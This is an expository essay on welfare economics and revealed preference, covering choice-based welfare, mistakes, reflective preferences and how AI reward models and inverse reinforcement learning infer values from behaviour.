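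### Lunch in the morning and at noon

If the official counts all her choices, P* does not rank vegetables against a hamburger, because the woman picks vegetables in the morning and the hamburger at noon. But if she never orders cold porridge when either dish is available, P* ranks both above porridge, so a canteen that serves only porridge could improve her lunch by switching to either.

To rank the two dishes, the official has to disregard some of her choices. Vegetables rank higher if he disregards the choices she makes at noon, and the hamburger ranks higher if he disregards those she makes in the morning. Some people would trust the morning choice because she makes it at a distance from the food, while others would trust the noon choice because she fully appreciates what eating the hamburger would be like only then. Bernheim and Rangel hold that this can't be settled from her choices,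 and they want anyone who disregards a choice to say so and justify it, where possible with objective evidence. An official who wants to close the hamburger stand therefore has to explain why her noon order doesn't count. An economist who judges her welfare from the till records is ignoring her morning choices, and has to justify that too.

Asking the woman which of her choices to follow does not help, because if the official asks her at breakfast, her answer is another choice made before the food is in front of her. Counting her choices doesn't help much either, because the result depends on what is counted. Suppose she would pick vegetables if asked on any of the five days before a lunch, and the hamburger only at the lunch itself. Counting by day favors vegetables by five to one. But if she orders in advance ten times a year and at the counter 200 times, counting her orders favors the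 hamburger by twenty to one.

Bernheim and Rangel argue that the best reason to disregard a choice is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. If the woman ordered the hamburger because she did not notice the vegetable dish on the back of the menu, the official can ignore that order. They call a choice a mistake if the person made it in a suspect situation like this one and her choices in other situations contradict it. Evidence of a misunderstanding can come from psychology or neuroscience. In earlier work on addiction, they argued that repeated drug use damages the brain's ability to forecast rewards around things associated with the drug. They would therefore judge an addict's welfare by choices he makes away from those cues, such as committing himself in advance.

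The smell of frying might affect Beth in a similar way, but showing this would take evidence, and hunger or craving alone does not show that she has misunderstood anything. It seems reasonable for the official to draw no conclusion about one person's lunch. That is harder to accept when a gambler asks the casino every morning to ban him and tries to get in every evening. Under Bernheim and Rangel's method, the official has no grounds for saying that the ban is good for him unless someone can show that he misjudges his options in the evening.

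### When the meal is the same either way

Amy's case is different because she eats vegetables whether or not a hamburger is on the menu. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, having to resist the hamburger still lowers her utility by 3. Bernheim and Rangel's method does not capture this loss if the options are simply meals. They treat choosing a menu and then a dish as a single choice from all the dishes on all the menus, made in two steps. A hamburger therefore counts as available when Amy picks vegetables, whichever restaurant she books. The restaurant changes only the steps, which are an ancillary condition, and Bernheim and Rangel show that the welfare effect of changing an ancillary condition alone is always ambiguous.

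The method also fails to give a seemingly obvious ranking if Amy pays to avoid the hamburger. Suppose the meatless restaurant charges £2 more for the same vegetables, and she books it. She has chosen to pay £2 extra for vegetables she could have had at the ordinary price, so by the definition of P*, the official can no longer say that the cheaper lunch is better for her. Gul and Pesendorfer would take the £2 as evidence of how much worse off temptation makes her.

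An economist could solve this by treating "vegetables with no hamburger on offer" and "vegetables with a hamburger on offer" as separate options. Bernheim and Rangel's method allows this because it works however the economist defines the options. Amy's booking then shows that she is better off with no hamburger on offer. But if the official wants to remove the hamburger himself, he again has to assume that she would feel the same whether she or he removed it.

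### Identifying mistakes

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin try to recover what a person wants while allowing that she sometimes fails to choose it. They make assumptions about how her errors affect her choices, then work backwards from the choices to her aims.

Suppose a fair coin has landed tails four times in a row. A man chooses a ticket that pays £10 if the next toss is heads over one that pays £11 if it is tails. If he wants only money, he must think that heads is more likely, perhaps because he believes heads is due. He is wrong, so an economist can conclude that the £11 ticket would have been better for him, even though he chose the other one.

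This gives a definite answer, but it assumes that he wants only money and that a pound is worth the same to him whichever way the coin lands. If he enjoys backing heads after a run of tails, he made no mistake. Bernheim and Rangel accept that an economist can sometimes work out which options a person thought she had and reinterpret her choice accordingly, but they suspect that in most cases nobody yet knows enough about how people think to do this.

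Bernheim adds that two theories of a person's mistakes can fit all of his choices and still disagree about what is good for him. The man who takes $20 today over $30 in a month plans to wait for the $30 when both payments are a month further away. One theory is that he really values later money as much as money today but gets carried away by the prospect of immediate cash, so taking the $20 is the mistake. The other is that he really values money 40 percent less for each month he has to wait, but anxiety about the distant future makes him give it too much weight. Then $20 in one month is worth $12 today to him and $30 in two months is worth $10.80, so planning to wait is the mistake. No further choices between payments could show which theory is right. Bernheim thinks that psychology and neuroscience can identify the motives at work, but he doesn't see how they could show which motives are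 preferences and which interfere with them.

In his later paper, Bernheim warns that economists reason in a circle if they identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences and identify true preferences from choices that are not mistaken. He avoids this by counting a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstands what it leads to. In his example, a woman picks a yellow box over a red one because she remembers the yellow box containing bananas. It actually contains pears, and the red one contains apples, which she prefers to pears. An official can overrule her choice of box without questioning her taste in fruit.

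Bernheim also doubts that people always have a true preference to recover. Someone may be worried about money, pleased with her wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall sense of how well off she is. When she has to choose, she weighs these things, and she may weigh them differently next time. If so, no single ranking underlies her conflicting choices, and an economist who corrects them until they agree has invented one. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to such corrections on related grounds.

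### Combining choices with reported feelings

Bernheim and colleagues try to solve the problem of the man who always shares by asking people about several feelings and using their choices to estimate how much each feeling matters to them. They then apply these weights to the feelings people report when someone else makes the decision. They ask about several feelings rather than just happiness because a person rating her happiness has to combine many feelings into one number, and the word "happiness" may lead her to combine them differently from the way she would when choosing.

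In 2021 they tested the method in an online experiment, and their main results come from 2,365 participants. Each participant played seven games in which she divided money with a partner. In one game, she could take $2 and give her partner $2, or take $4 and leave the partner with nothing. In other rounds a computer chose the division, and the partner would learn that the participant was not responsible. On a scale from 1 to 5, the participant rated how each outcome made her feel in terms of guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction.

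The share of participants who chose the more equal division ranged from 32 percent, when it gave the partner only 50 cents, to 83 percent, when an equal split cost the participant only 50 cents. With the other ratings held fixed, participants were 13 percentage points less likely to choose an option with the highest guilt rating than one with the lowest. Guilt, unfairness and financial satisfaction all helped predict choices even after the researchers controlled for happiness and overall satisfaction, so those two broad ratings do not capture everything people wanted.

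The researchers then converted the feelings into dollars. They compared each outcome with a sum that the computer assigned to the participant while her partner got nothing, so an assigned $4 was worth $4 by definition. Choosing to keep $4 when she could have split the money equally was worth only $2.31 on average. Across the seven games, the selfish division was worth $1.03 more when the computer chose it than when the participant did, and the more equal division was worth $0.37 more.

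Participants felt better about both kinds of division when someone else was responsible, but the improvement was larger for the selfish ones. An official who relied on participants' own choices would therefore overestimate how much they benefit from being given the more equal division. The average error was 80 cents when the researchers compared both options for every participant, including the option she had not picked. The official would also overestimate how many people are better off with the more equal division, by 7 percent in some games and more than 15 percent in others.

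This supports Bernheim's argument about guilt, but few participants can have been as extreme as the man in his example. When the alternative was keeping $4, participants valued an equal split they had chosen themselves at $4.34 on average. They valued an assigned $4 less than that, and they valued the more equal divisions even more when the computer chose them. So the average participant would apparently have preferred the equal split even if someone else had imposed it.

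The experiment also tested whether choices between menus measure welfare correctly. Some participants could leave a game for a fixed payment of $3 to $5, and their partners would never know that there had been a game. The game with the equal split and the $4 option was worth $4.11 to people judging by the payments for which they left, but $5.01 judging by the feelings they reported when they had to play. People felt worse about taking a payment to leave than about receiving the same sum from the computer, and they enjoyed the game less when they could have left it. In a game where the more equal option gave the partner only $1.50, the two estimates were almost the same, at $3.82 and $3.88. Economists who measure temptation by what people pay to avoid a menu may therefore be right in some cases and wrong in others, and they could not tell which from the payments.

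In surveys from 2025, Bernheim and colleagues asked 482 people about a case much closer to Beth's, in which the penalty for early withdrawals from retirement savings would rise from 10 to 30 percent to help savers control themselves. Forty-four percent said they would be better off with the higher penalty if they chose it themselves, but only 19 percent said so if the government imposed it. If these answers are accurate, an official who saw people volunteer for the penalty and then made it compulsory would help far fewer of them than he expected. But the question was hypothetical, and respondents who expected to be angry about a compulsory penalty may have been thinking more about the government than about their savings.

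The method depends on people using the rating scales in the same way when they choose and when someone chooses for them. The researchers could not check this directly, but weights estimated from the games with an exit predicted choices well in the games without one. They also got similar results when participants rated their feelings before choosing, which makes it less likely that people adjusted their ratings to justify what they had done. The stakes were only a few dollars, and guilt about a pension or an inheritance may work differently.

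A harder problem is the assumption that people ultimately want only states of mind. The younger sister, who gives to the campaign against torture out of duty, wants the torture to stop, whether or not she ever hears that it has. An economist who explains her choices by her feelings alone will have to attribute the gift to some feeling that goes with it, such as pride. He will then overestimate how much pride matters to her, and might conclude that a policy that made her proud but did nothing about torture was good for her.

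## Reflective preferences and their authority over choice

Suppose a gambler asks a casino every morning to ban him and tries to get in every evening. These choices conflict, and on their own they give an official no reason to follow one over the other. If he also says that he hates wanting to gamble, many people would side with the morning request, because it seems to express a reflective preference, one he endorses when he thinks calmly about his options and desires. Philosophers and economists have described such preferences in different ways, and their accounts can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person.

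### Four accounts of what a person really wants

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain desire. A man who finds opera boring can want to want to listen to it. Sider's handout *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a person's will as the desire that succeeds in producing action, and a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be one's will. Frankfurt illustrated the difference between second-order desires and volitions with a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better. The doctor doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug, so he has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

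Richard Jeffrey's "Preference among Preferences" (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974) deals with preferences instead of single desires. A smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining yet prefer to be someone who prefers abstaining. Sen extended the idea to complete rankings, which a person might rank by how moral it would be to act on each. The younger sister, who gives £50 a month to the campaign against torture, might put first a ranking that would lead her to give £200, second the one she acts on, and third one that serves only herself. She can then say she falls short of her ideal but does better than she might, which a simple wish to be more generous would not express.

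*A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* turns the idea into an economic model by defining "preferring a preference" as preferring to behave as if one held it. This definition makes the idea easier to connect with choices, but it leaves out part of what the smoker wants. If he behaved like a non-smoker for the rest of his life while craving a cigarette every hour, he would get what he preferred under this definition, but not the freedom from craving he had hoped for.

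In a 1977 essay, the economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and was in a good state of mind for making decisions. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, points out a difficulty with such hypothetical preferences. Someone who already had all the publicly available information might have no desire to read or learn. We can't infer from this whether reading is in the interest of the actual person, who knows much less.

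The philosophers Peter Railton and Michael Smith avoid this difficulty by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want for her actual self. In an example Railton gave in 1986, a traveller named Lonnie craves milk because it reminds him of home, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him feel worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, whatever he would choose for himself. Similarly, an all-knowing adviser who had no use for books could still want the actual person to read.

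### Two addicts and a woman who skips lunch

Frankfurt's best-known example is an unwilling addict. As an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout describes the case, the addict has a desire to take the drug and a desire not to, and he wants the second to determine what he does. He takes the drug anyway. A willing addict is just as dependent but likes being an addict, and would try to restore his craving if it began to fade.

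Suppose Grace has a healthy weight but is ashamed of her body. Every morning she resolves to skip lunch, and she wishes she did not get hungry, but at noon she eats.

| | Unwilling addict | Willing addict | Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Takes the drug | Takes the drug | Eats lunch |
| What a second-order volition favours | Abstaining | Taking the drug | Skipping lunch |
| What a preference among preferences favours | Abstaining | Taking the drug, unless he ranks his preferences by a moral standard | Skipping lunch |
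| What the person would want if informed and calm | Probably abstaining | Unclear | Probably eating lunch |
| What an informed adviser would want for the person | Probably giving up safely | Unclear | Probably eating lunch |

The accounts nearly agree about the unwilling addict, which may be why philosophers use him so often, but they can still lead to different recommendations. If he were calm and free of his dependence, he would want none of the drug, but an adviser who knew that stopping suddenly would make him ill might want him to take a smaller dose each week.

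Frankfurt's account supports the willing addict's choice, but Frankfurt was asking what makes a will free, not what is good for a person. In a passage quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College, he writes that someone may lack free will even if his will matches his second-order volitions, because the match may be "only a happy chance". This is true of the willing addict, who would take the drug even if he wanted not to. A reader could accept Frankfurt's view of free will and still think the drug is ruining the addict.

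Sen's rankings can lead to a different answer from Frankfurt's volitions. If the willing addict spends money his children need, he may enjoy his addiction and still judge that it would be more moral to act on a ranking that put the drug last. Harsanyi's account gives no clear answer, because a man addicted since 15 might change his mind if he knew what life was like without the drug, while a man who has lived both ways and knows the risks might not. An economist could say that an addict is never in a fit state to decide about his drug, but this would settle the case by definition.

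Grace is the hardest case for accounts based on second-order desires, because they give a desire that comes from shame authority over whether she eats lunch. If she is ashamed because she wrongly believes she is overweight, learning the facts will correct her mistake. But she may know that her weight is healthy and feel ashamed anyway. Harsanyi then has to say that shame is a bad state of mind for making decisions and calm is a good one. That seems right about Grace, but it relies on a judgement about shame, since she already knows the relevant facts.

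### Whether a choice made in advance is reflective

If Grace had to commit in the morning to having lunch or skipping it, shame would lead her to choose no lunch. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, skipping lunch would then rank higher on her commitment ranking, u, and lunch would be her temptation, because the ranking is based on what a person picks in advance, whatever her reasons.

Choices made in advance can also depend on how people feel when they make them. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack, either healthy (such as an apple) or unhealthy (such as a Mars bar), for delivery a week later. Some workers chose after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier. For the same delivery time, those who chose late in the afternoon were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack. An economist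 who treated these choices as evidence of u would estimate one ranking after lunch and another late in the afternoon.

Someone who chooses in advance may also not know what the moment will be like. Suppose a woman expecting her first child writes a birth plan that refuses pain relief, then asks for it during labour. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, pain relief counts as a temptation. But she may have been wrong about how much the pain would matter to her, in which case her request in labour is the better informed choice. If she had already given birth twice without pain relief and was glad both times, her plan would be much stronger evidence of what she wants.

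*Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* distinguishes a person who alternates between preferences because she identifies with several roles or goals from one whose single preference changes with experience. A woman who changes her mind during labour could be either. To find out which, a midwife would have to ask her whether she identifies with the change, and her answer might differ a month later.

Pride and fear can also produce advance choices. A man may sign up for a marathon because his colleagues are watching, and a woman who grew up poor may lock away her savings because any spending frightens her. So u is a reflective preference only if the person would still endorse it after learning what the moment would be like and considering why she wanted to bind herself.

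### The argument for giving reflection authority

Suppose an economist has found a preference that does meet these conditions, and it conflicts with what the person chooses. The argument for following it is:

1. People sometimes choose what they would reject after calm, informed thought about their options and their own desires.
2. They would reject such a choice because they would recognise a fault in it, such as a false belief or a craving they do not regard as a reason.
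3. When a person would recognise a fault of this kind, her corrected view is a better guide to what is good for her than her choice is.
4. So when her choice and her reflective preference conflict, anyone who wants to do her good should give more weight to the reflective preference.

The example of the man who drinks the poisoned gin is enough to establish premise 1. Premise 2 is less secure, because reflection can add faults as well as remove them. A man who thinks carefully about two jobs may compare the salaries and commutes but forget that he likes the people at one of them, since that is harder to put on a list. A quick choice might have taken his liking for them into account.

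Premise 3 is attractive because it judges a person by her own standards. Infante and colleagues contrast this with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be acting for the child's good, but no reason the child can understand makes his choice a mistake, so the premise doesn't apply to him, though it does apply to the man with the gin.

The conclusion is only about how much weight to give a preference, and it doesn't justify forcing a person to do what she would endorse on reflection. A friend who accepts it may do no more than remind the gambler of what he said that morning.

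### Desires about desires about desires

It isn't obvious why a desire should gain authority by being about another desire. Grace's wish not to be hungry is a second-order desire, and she could also wish to be rid of it, because she can see that it comes from shame. If a desire has authority only when she endorses it through a higher-order desire, her second-order desire needs a third-order one, which needs a fourth, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no further question arises. This stops the regress, but Grace could identify just as decisively with her shame.

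On Hausman's view, a preference takes into account everything a person considers relevant, which makes it puzzling that someone could prefer to have a different preference. Suppose a smoker prefers smoking to abstaining in this sense. If he had the opposite preference, he would abstain, which he ranks lower, so he has a reason to be glad of the preference he has. If he regrets it, either his ranking left something out or he dislikes having the preference for some other reason, such as the hourly craving that comes with it.

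A better defence of reflection rests on the reasons behind a desire rather than the desire's level. The unwilling addict may object to his craving for the drug because he is losing his job over it and no longer gets much pleasure from it. These facts would count against taking the drug even if he had never formed a desire about his desires. Grace's shame gives her no comparable reason to skip lunch.

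### The inner rational agent

Economists often say that when they correct people's choices, they are recovering what people already want. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized this idea through their work on nudges, which change people's choices by changing how the options are presented. Thaler and Sunstein want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", by which they mean judged by the choices people would make if they paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

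Infante and colleagues call this approach preference purification. They object that it treats each person as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts them. No psychological theory they know of supports this view. Mental processes produce a person's consistent choices as well as her inconsistent ones, so economists can't assume that removing psychological influences would leave consistent preferences. Some economists identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective system that many psychologists distinguish from a fast, automatic one. But the slow system evolved later and seems mainly to help the fast one with difficult problems, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

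They also argue that perfect reasoning would not always produce consistent choices. In their example, Joe picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner, an imaginary character, has Joe's feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, and he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it.

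If a perfectly rational person had to settle on one ranking and keep to it, SuperReasoner could do so only by making one up. An economist could not discover what he would make up, and it would not be a preference Joe had all along.

The same problem arises when economists know exactly how a context affects people. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had been given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. People seem to pay more attention to losses than to equal gains, which explains the gap but doesn't show which price is a mistake.

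Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. When energy companies sell the same product under different tariffs, a customer who pays more for the same amount has almost certainly made a mistake. Anyone can check which bill is higher, but there is no similar way to rank a mug against $5 or cake against fruit.

### Correcting preferences without an inner agent

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions the criticism that preference purification has no psychological basis. In his main example, as described by Beck (2022) in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, a woman cares about her health and knows that sugar binges are bad for it, but she sometimes binges anyway and always regrets it. Hausman concludes that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational. He bases this on her concern, knowledge and regret, not on an agent inside her. Infante, Lecouteux and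 Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, reply that he still implicitly relies on one.

Beck tries to settle the dispute by defining corrected preferences without mentioning how anyone arrives at them. They are the preferences of an imaginary version of the person, one whose attitudes are consistent but otherwise as close as possible to the person's actual ones. In the sugar case, the woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and believes that the choice is up to her. Given these attitudes, she is consistent only if she also intends to choose fruit. Replacing her intention to eat cake with an intention to eat fruit removes the conflict and changes little else.

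This answers the objection about psychology, because nobody has to find the imaginary woman inside the real one. But other small changes would also make her consistent. She could give up her intention to stay healthy, or decide that an occasional cake does her health no harm, which may well be true. Her regret is some reason to keep the intention and change the order, but she could also come to think that she regrets cake too much.

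Beck acknowledges that several consistent versions of a person may be equally close to her. He also leaves open how to measure closeness, including whether dropping an attitude is a bigger change than revising it. Harsanyi's account and the ideal-adviser accounts have a similar difficulty, because what a person would want after learning everything may depend on what she learned first and how vividly she imagined it. So anyone who asks her to reflect, including the designer of an AI system meant to help users reflect, has to decide what to show her.

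Beck also asks why an imaginary person's preferences should matter to the real one. He draws on a proposal by Hausman and Michael McPherson that a person's preferences are evidence of her welfare if they concern her own welfare, rest on the relevant facts and are free of rational flaws. On this view, corrected preferences are better evidence, but they don't constitute welfare and can still be wrong. Grace's would be wrong if the closest consistent version of her simply skipped lunch more reliably.

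### Valuing opportunity instead

Infante and colleagues conclude that economics needs an approach that does not assume a kind of rational agency with no known psychological basis. They suggest that economists could keep adjusting inconsistent preferences to fit their models, provided they treat the result as a useful simplification and not as what people really want. The alternative they suggest is a standard that respects people's choices without referring to underlying preferences, such as Sugden's opportunity criterion. As Thoma explains this criterion, a person is better off whenever she gains options without losing any. The criterion does not rank what she picks, so her choices need not be consistent. But it does not determine whether she is better off when she gains some options and loses others, as when a canteen replaces its hamburger with a curry.

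Sugden thinks economists should address their advice to citizens, not to a benevolent planner. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that each citizen should be able to see that an arrangement is in her own interest. Joe may know that he takes whatever is at the front of the counter and still want a cafeteria that lets him do that. If he regards officials as his agents rather than his guardians, he has a reason to object when they arrange the counter to correct his choices.

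The gambler fits this picture less well because he is asking for fewer options. A defender of the criterion could point out that a casino expands his options in the morning by offering him a ban, since he can decline it. But in the evening the ban leaves him with fewer options, so someone who values only opportunity has to decide when to count them. Amy's case raises the same problem, since she is glad to find no hamburger on the restaurant's menu.

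Thoma accepts most of the criticism of the inner rational agent but does not think it justifies giving up on ranking what people get. She poses a dilemma for economists who rely on hidden preferences. If these preferences are actual states of mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently must be acting against their better judgement, which is implausible. If they are only what a person would want in other circumstances, they may not express that person's own point of view.

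Her solution is to treat desires about the features of options as more basic than preferences between the options. A customer in a cafeteria may want food that is healthy, tasty and cheap, and combine these desires into a preference only when she has to choose. Suppose one snack is healthy and tasty but expensive, another is tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and a third is cheap and healthy but bland. If her desires are not precise enough to settle which feature matters most, she may reasonably pick whichever snack is at eye level. A stale, expensive and unhealthy pastry would rank below all three however she weighed her desires.

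This gives Thoma a defence of Bernheim and Rangel's relation P*. If the customer never picks the pastry when any of the three snacks is available, P* ranks all three above the pastry. If her choices among the snacks vary with the display, P* leaves them unranked against each other. An economist who uses P* this way does not have to assume that the customer has a hidden ranking or that either choice was a mistake.

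Thoma's defence works well for the cafeteria but less well for the unwilling addict. If he takes the drug whenever it is available, P* ranks taking it above abstaining. If he also understands what the drug does, the economist can't set those choices aside as mistakes. But if his interests depend on his underlying desires, as Thoma proposes, then his desires to keep his job and to be free of the drug count too. His choices, though regular, are then poor evidence of what serves him best, and an economist who knows about those desires has a reason to doubt the ranking.

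Thoma also raises a worry about her own approach, which lets economists overrule people who choose the wrong means to their ends. If respect for people requires us to accept their judgements about what is good for them even when those judgements are wrong, it may also require us to accept their mistakes about how to get it.

### Counting reflection without a hidden ranking

Leonard Savage's theory of bets requires a person's choices to be consistent, but he once found on reflection that his own were not. The French economist Maurice Allais had asked him to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4, and Savage preferred 1 and 4. He later rewrote the gambles as prizes for a hundred lottery tickets, one of which would win.

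| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

In each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage picks. For tickets 1 to 11, the choice between Gambles 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000, and decided he would not. He therefore changed his second choice to Gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error.

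Infante and colleagues reply that Savage had only found a third inclination and decided to trust it over the others. Someone else could look at the same table, keep both original choices, and reject the rule that makes them inconsistent. This is a good objection to the claim that Savage had preferred Gamble 3 all along. But he had still learned that he could not keep both of his first answers and also accept a rule he believed in. That gave him a reason to revise one of them, even if no ranking in his mind had already determined which.

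The official can use the gambler's reflections in the same way. Suppose he tells her that he goes back every evening because he feels sure a win is due, and that he is losing the rent. His belief about the win is false, and he cares about losing the rent. Both facts count against the evening choice, even if he has no settled view on how gambling compares with other ways to spend his time. If he says only that his father would have been ashamed of him, she should ask whether he shares his father's opinion before she gives the morning request any extra weight.

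## Learning a person's values from behaviour in AI systems

The developers of an AI system that recommends videos or answers questions rarely talk to its users. They mostly work from records of what people clicked, watched or rated, and they usually rely on some version of revealed preference to infer what users want.

### From behaviour to a reward function

In reinforcement learning, developers train a system to collect as much reward as it can, as measured by a reward function that gives a number to each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's actions and searches for a reward function that would explain them. If a taxi driver takes the motorway at noon and the back streets at five, a reward function that penalises minutes in traffic would explain both choices.

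In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain that developers often prefer inferring a driver's reward function to having the system copy the driver, because a reward function can carry over to a new environment and may let the system do better than the driver. A system that had learned to avoid traffic could still do so in another city, where a memorised set of the driver's turns would be useless.

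People don't always pick what they value most, so most methods allow for random error. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common assumption, Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability that a person picks option c is proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of c).

If β is zero, she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. In between, she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. (This β is unrelated to the one in the model of present bias.)

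With two options and a β of 1, the assumption becomes

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x) − r(y)])),

which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Developers use it to fit reward models, which are functions fitted to human choices or ratings that an AI system then learns to maximise. In the usual procedure, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers adjust r until it makes the picks people actually made as probable as possible, then train the system to give answers with a high r. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chat assistants.

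If two answers have the same r, the formula predicts that people will pick each half the time. If r is 1 higher for one answer, it predicts that people will pick that answer 73 percent of the time, and if r is 2 higher, 88 percent. The predictions depend only on differences in r, as *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) notes, so adding 5 to every answer's r doesn't change them.

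*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the formula also can't represent preferences that run in a circle. Suppose two thirds of people pick soup over salad, two thirds pick salad over pasta, and two thirds pick pasta over soup. To match these choices, the score would have to fall by about 0.7 from soup to salad, again from salad to pasta, and again from pasta back to soup, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three dishes the same score and predicts an even split between each pair. An economist testing for consistency would reject this record, but a developer who looks only at the fitted scores would still get a result.

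### What each use assumes

A developer who only wants to predict the next click need not accept any of the three claims about revealed preference. If she takes r as a measure of what users want, she needs a mild form of the evidence claim, which treats clicks as good evidence without ruling out surveys. If she then builds a system that maximises r on users' behalf, she also needs the authority claim, or at least the part about what others should provide. She does not need the definition claim for any of these uses, although a developer who accepts it will hardly notice the step from predicting choices to knowing preferences.

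Inverse reinforcement learning depends on the same claims when it is meant to serve the person observed. A company that studies taxi drivers to build a better taxi can assume less, because it is interested in the drivers' skill, not their welfare.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the raters whose choices train reward models for chat assistants usually judge something specific, such as how well an answer follows the instructions. A teacher who marks one essay above another is judging the essays, not saying which would make her own life go better. Her marks are good evidence about essays, so a developer can fairly safely use an r fitted to them to improve essays. Using the same r as a guide to what is good for users in general is riskier.

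### A lunch app for Amy and Beth

In an invented example, an app records what Amy and Beth each order when vegetables and a hamburger are both on the menu, and its developers fit a reward model to the orders. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, lunchtime choices maximise u + v, so with enough data the fitted reward r equals u + v plus a constant. If the orders contain as much random error as the formula assumes, Amy has vegetables on about 95 percent of days, and Beth has a hamburger on about 88 percent.

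| | Amy | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburger minus vegetables, by the fitted r | −3 | +2 |
| Hamburger minus vegetables, by u | −6 | −6 |
| Effect of adding a hamburger to a menu of vegetables, by the fitted r | 0 | +2 |
| Effect of adding it in Gul and Pesendorfer's model | −3 | −6 |

(The last two rows ignore the random error.)

The app ranks the dishes wrongly for Beth. If it recommended restaurants, it would send her to the one with hamburgers, and her orders there would look like evidence that she was satisfied with the recommendation. The app ranks the dishes correctly for Amy, but it treats adding a hamburger to the menu as harmless, even though the addition makes her worse off by 3.

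More data of the same kind would fix neither error. Observing ten thousand of Beth's lunches instead of ten would only make the developers' estimate of the difference, +2, more precise. A record of which restaurants the two women book in the morning would help, because the bookings depend on u and v separately. But to conclude that −6 is the right number for Beth, the developers would also have to decide that her morning ranking is the one to serve.

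### Separating values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this last decision can't come from behaviour alone. They represent what a person wants as a reward function R, and how she turns wants into actions as a planner p, which includes all her reasoning, biases and lapses. Given R, the planner produces a policy, a rule for what she does in every situation. To learn her values, an observer has to work back from the policy to the pair (p, R).

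Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. Beth's hamburger orders, for example, fit four different explanations. She may want hamburgers and choose well, want vegetables and give in to temptation, want vegetables but have a perverse planner that always picks what she likes least, or want nothing in particular and order by reflex.

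Other gaps in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Behaviour can't reveal the scale of the rewards, but this does no harm because doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. If a driver's route fits two reward functions, watching him in more cities can help to decide between them. But the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The possible loss is also large. Whatever a system does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest that any system could have.

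The paper's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation of the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't reveal what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program for it. A program that describes Beth's behaviour needs only a few more lines to add "and she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does", so this absurd explanation is about as simple as any can be. Adding two minus signs to a program for a sensible explanation also turns it into its opposite. One reverses what she wants, and the other makes her pursue the reverse of what she wants. Simplicity therefore can't show whether Beth wants vegetables or wants to avoid them.

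They also argue that the explanation people would accept is much more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to include how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, an irrelevant number influenced what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. This part is a conjecture, supported by examples instead of a proof.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable desire or a mistake, and that these cannot come from observation. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Gul and Pesendorfer rely on one when they treat the morning choice as free of temptation. A developer can safely rule out the possibility that users always do what they like least. Choosing an assumption for Beth is harder, because reasonable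 people disagree about whether the booking or the hamburger is the mistake.

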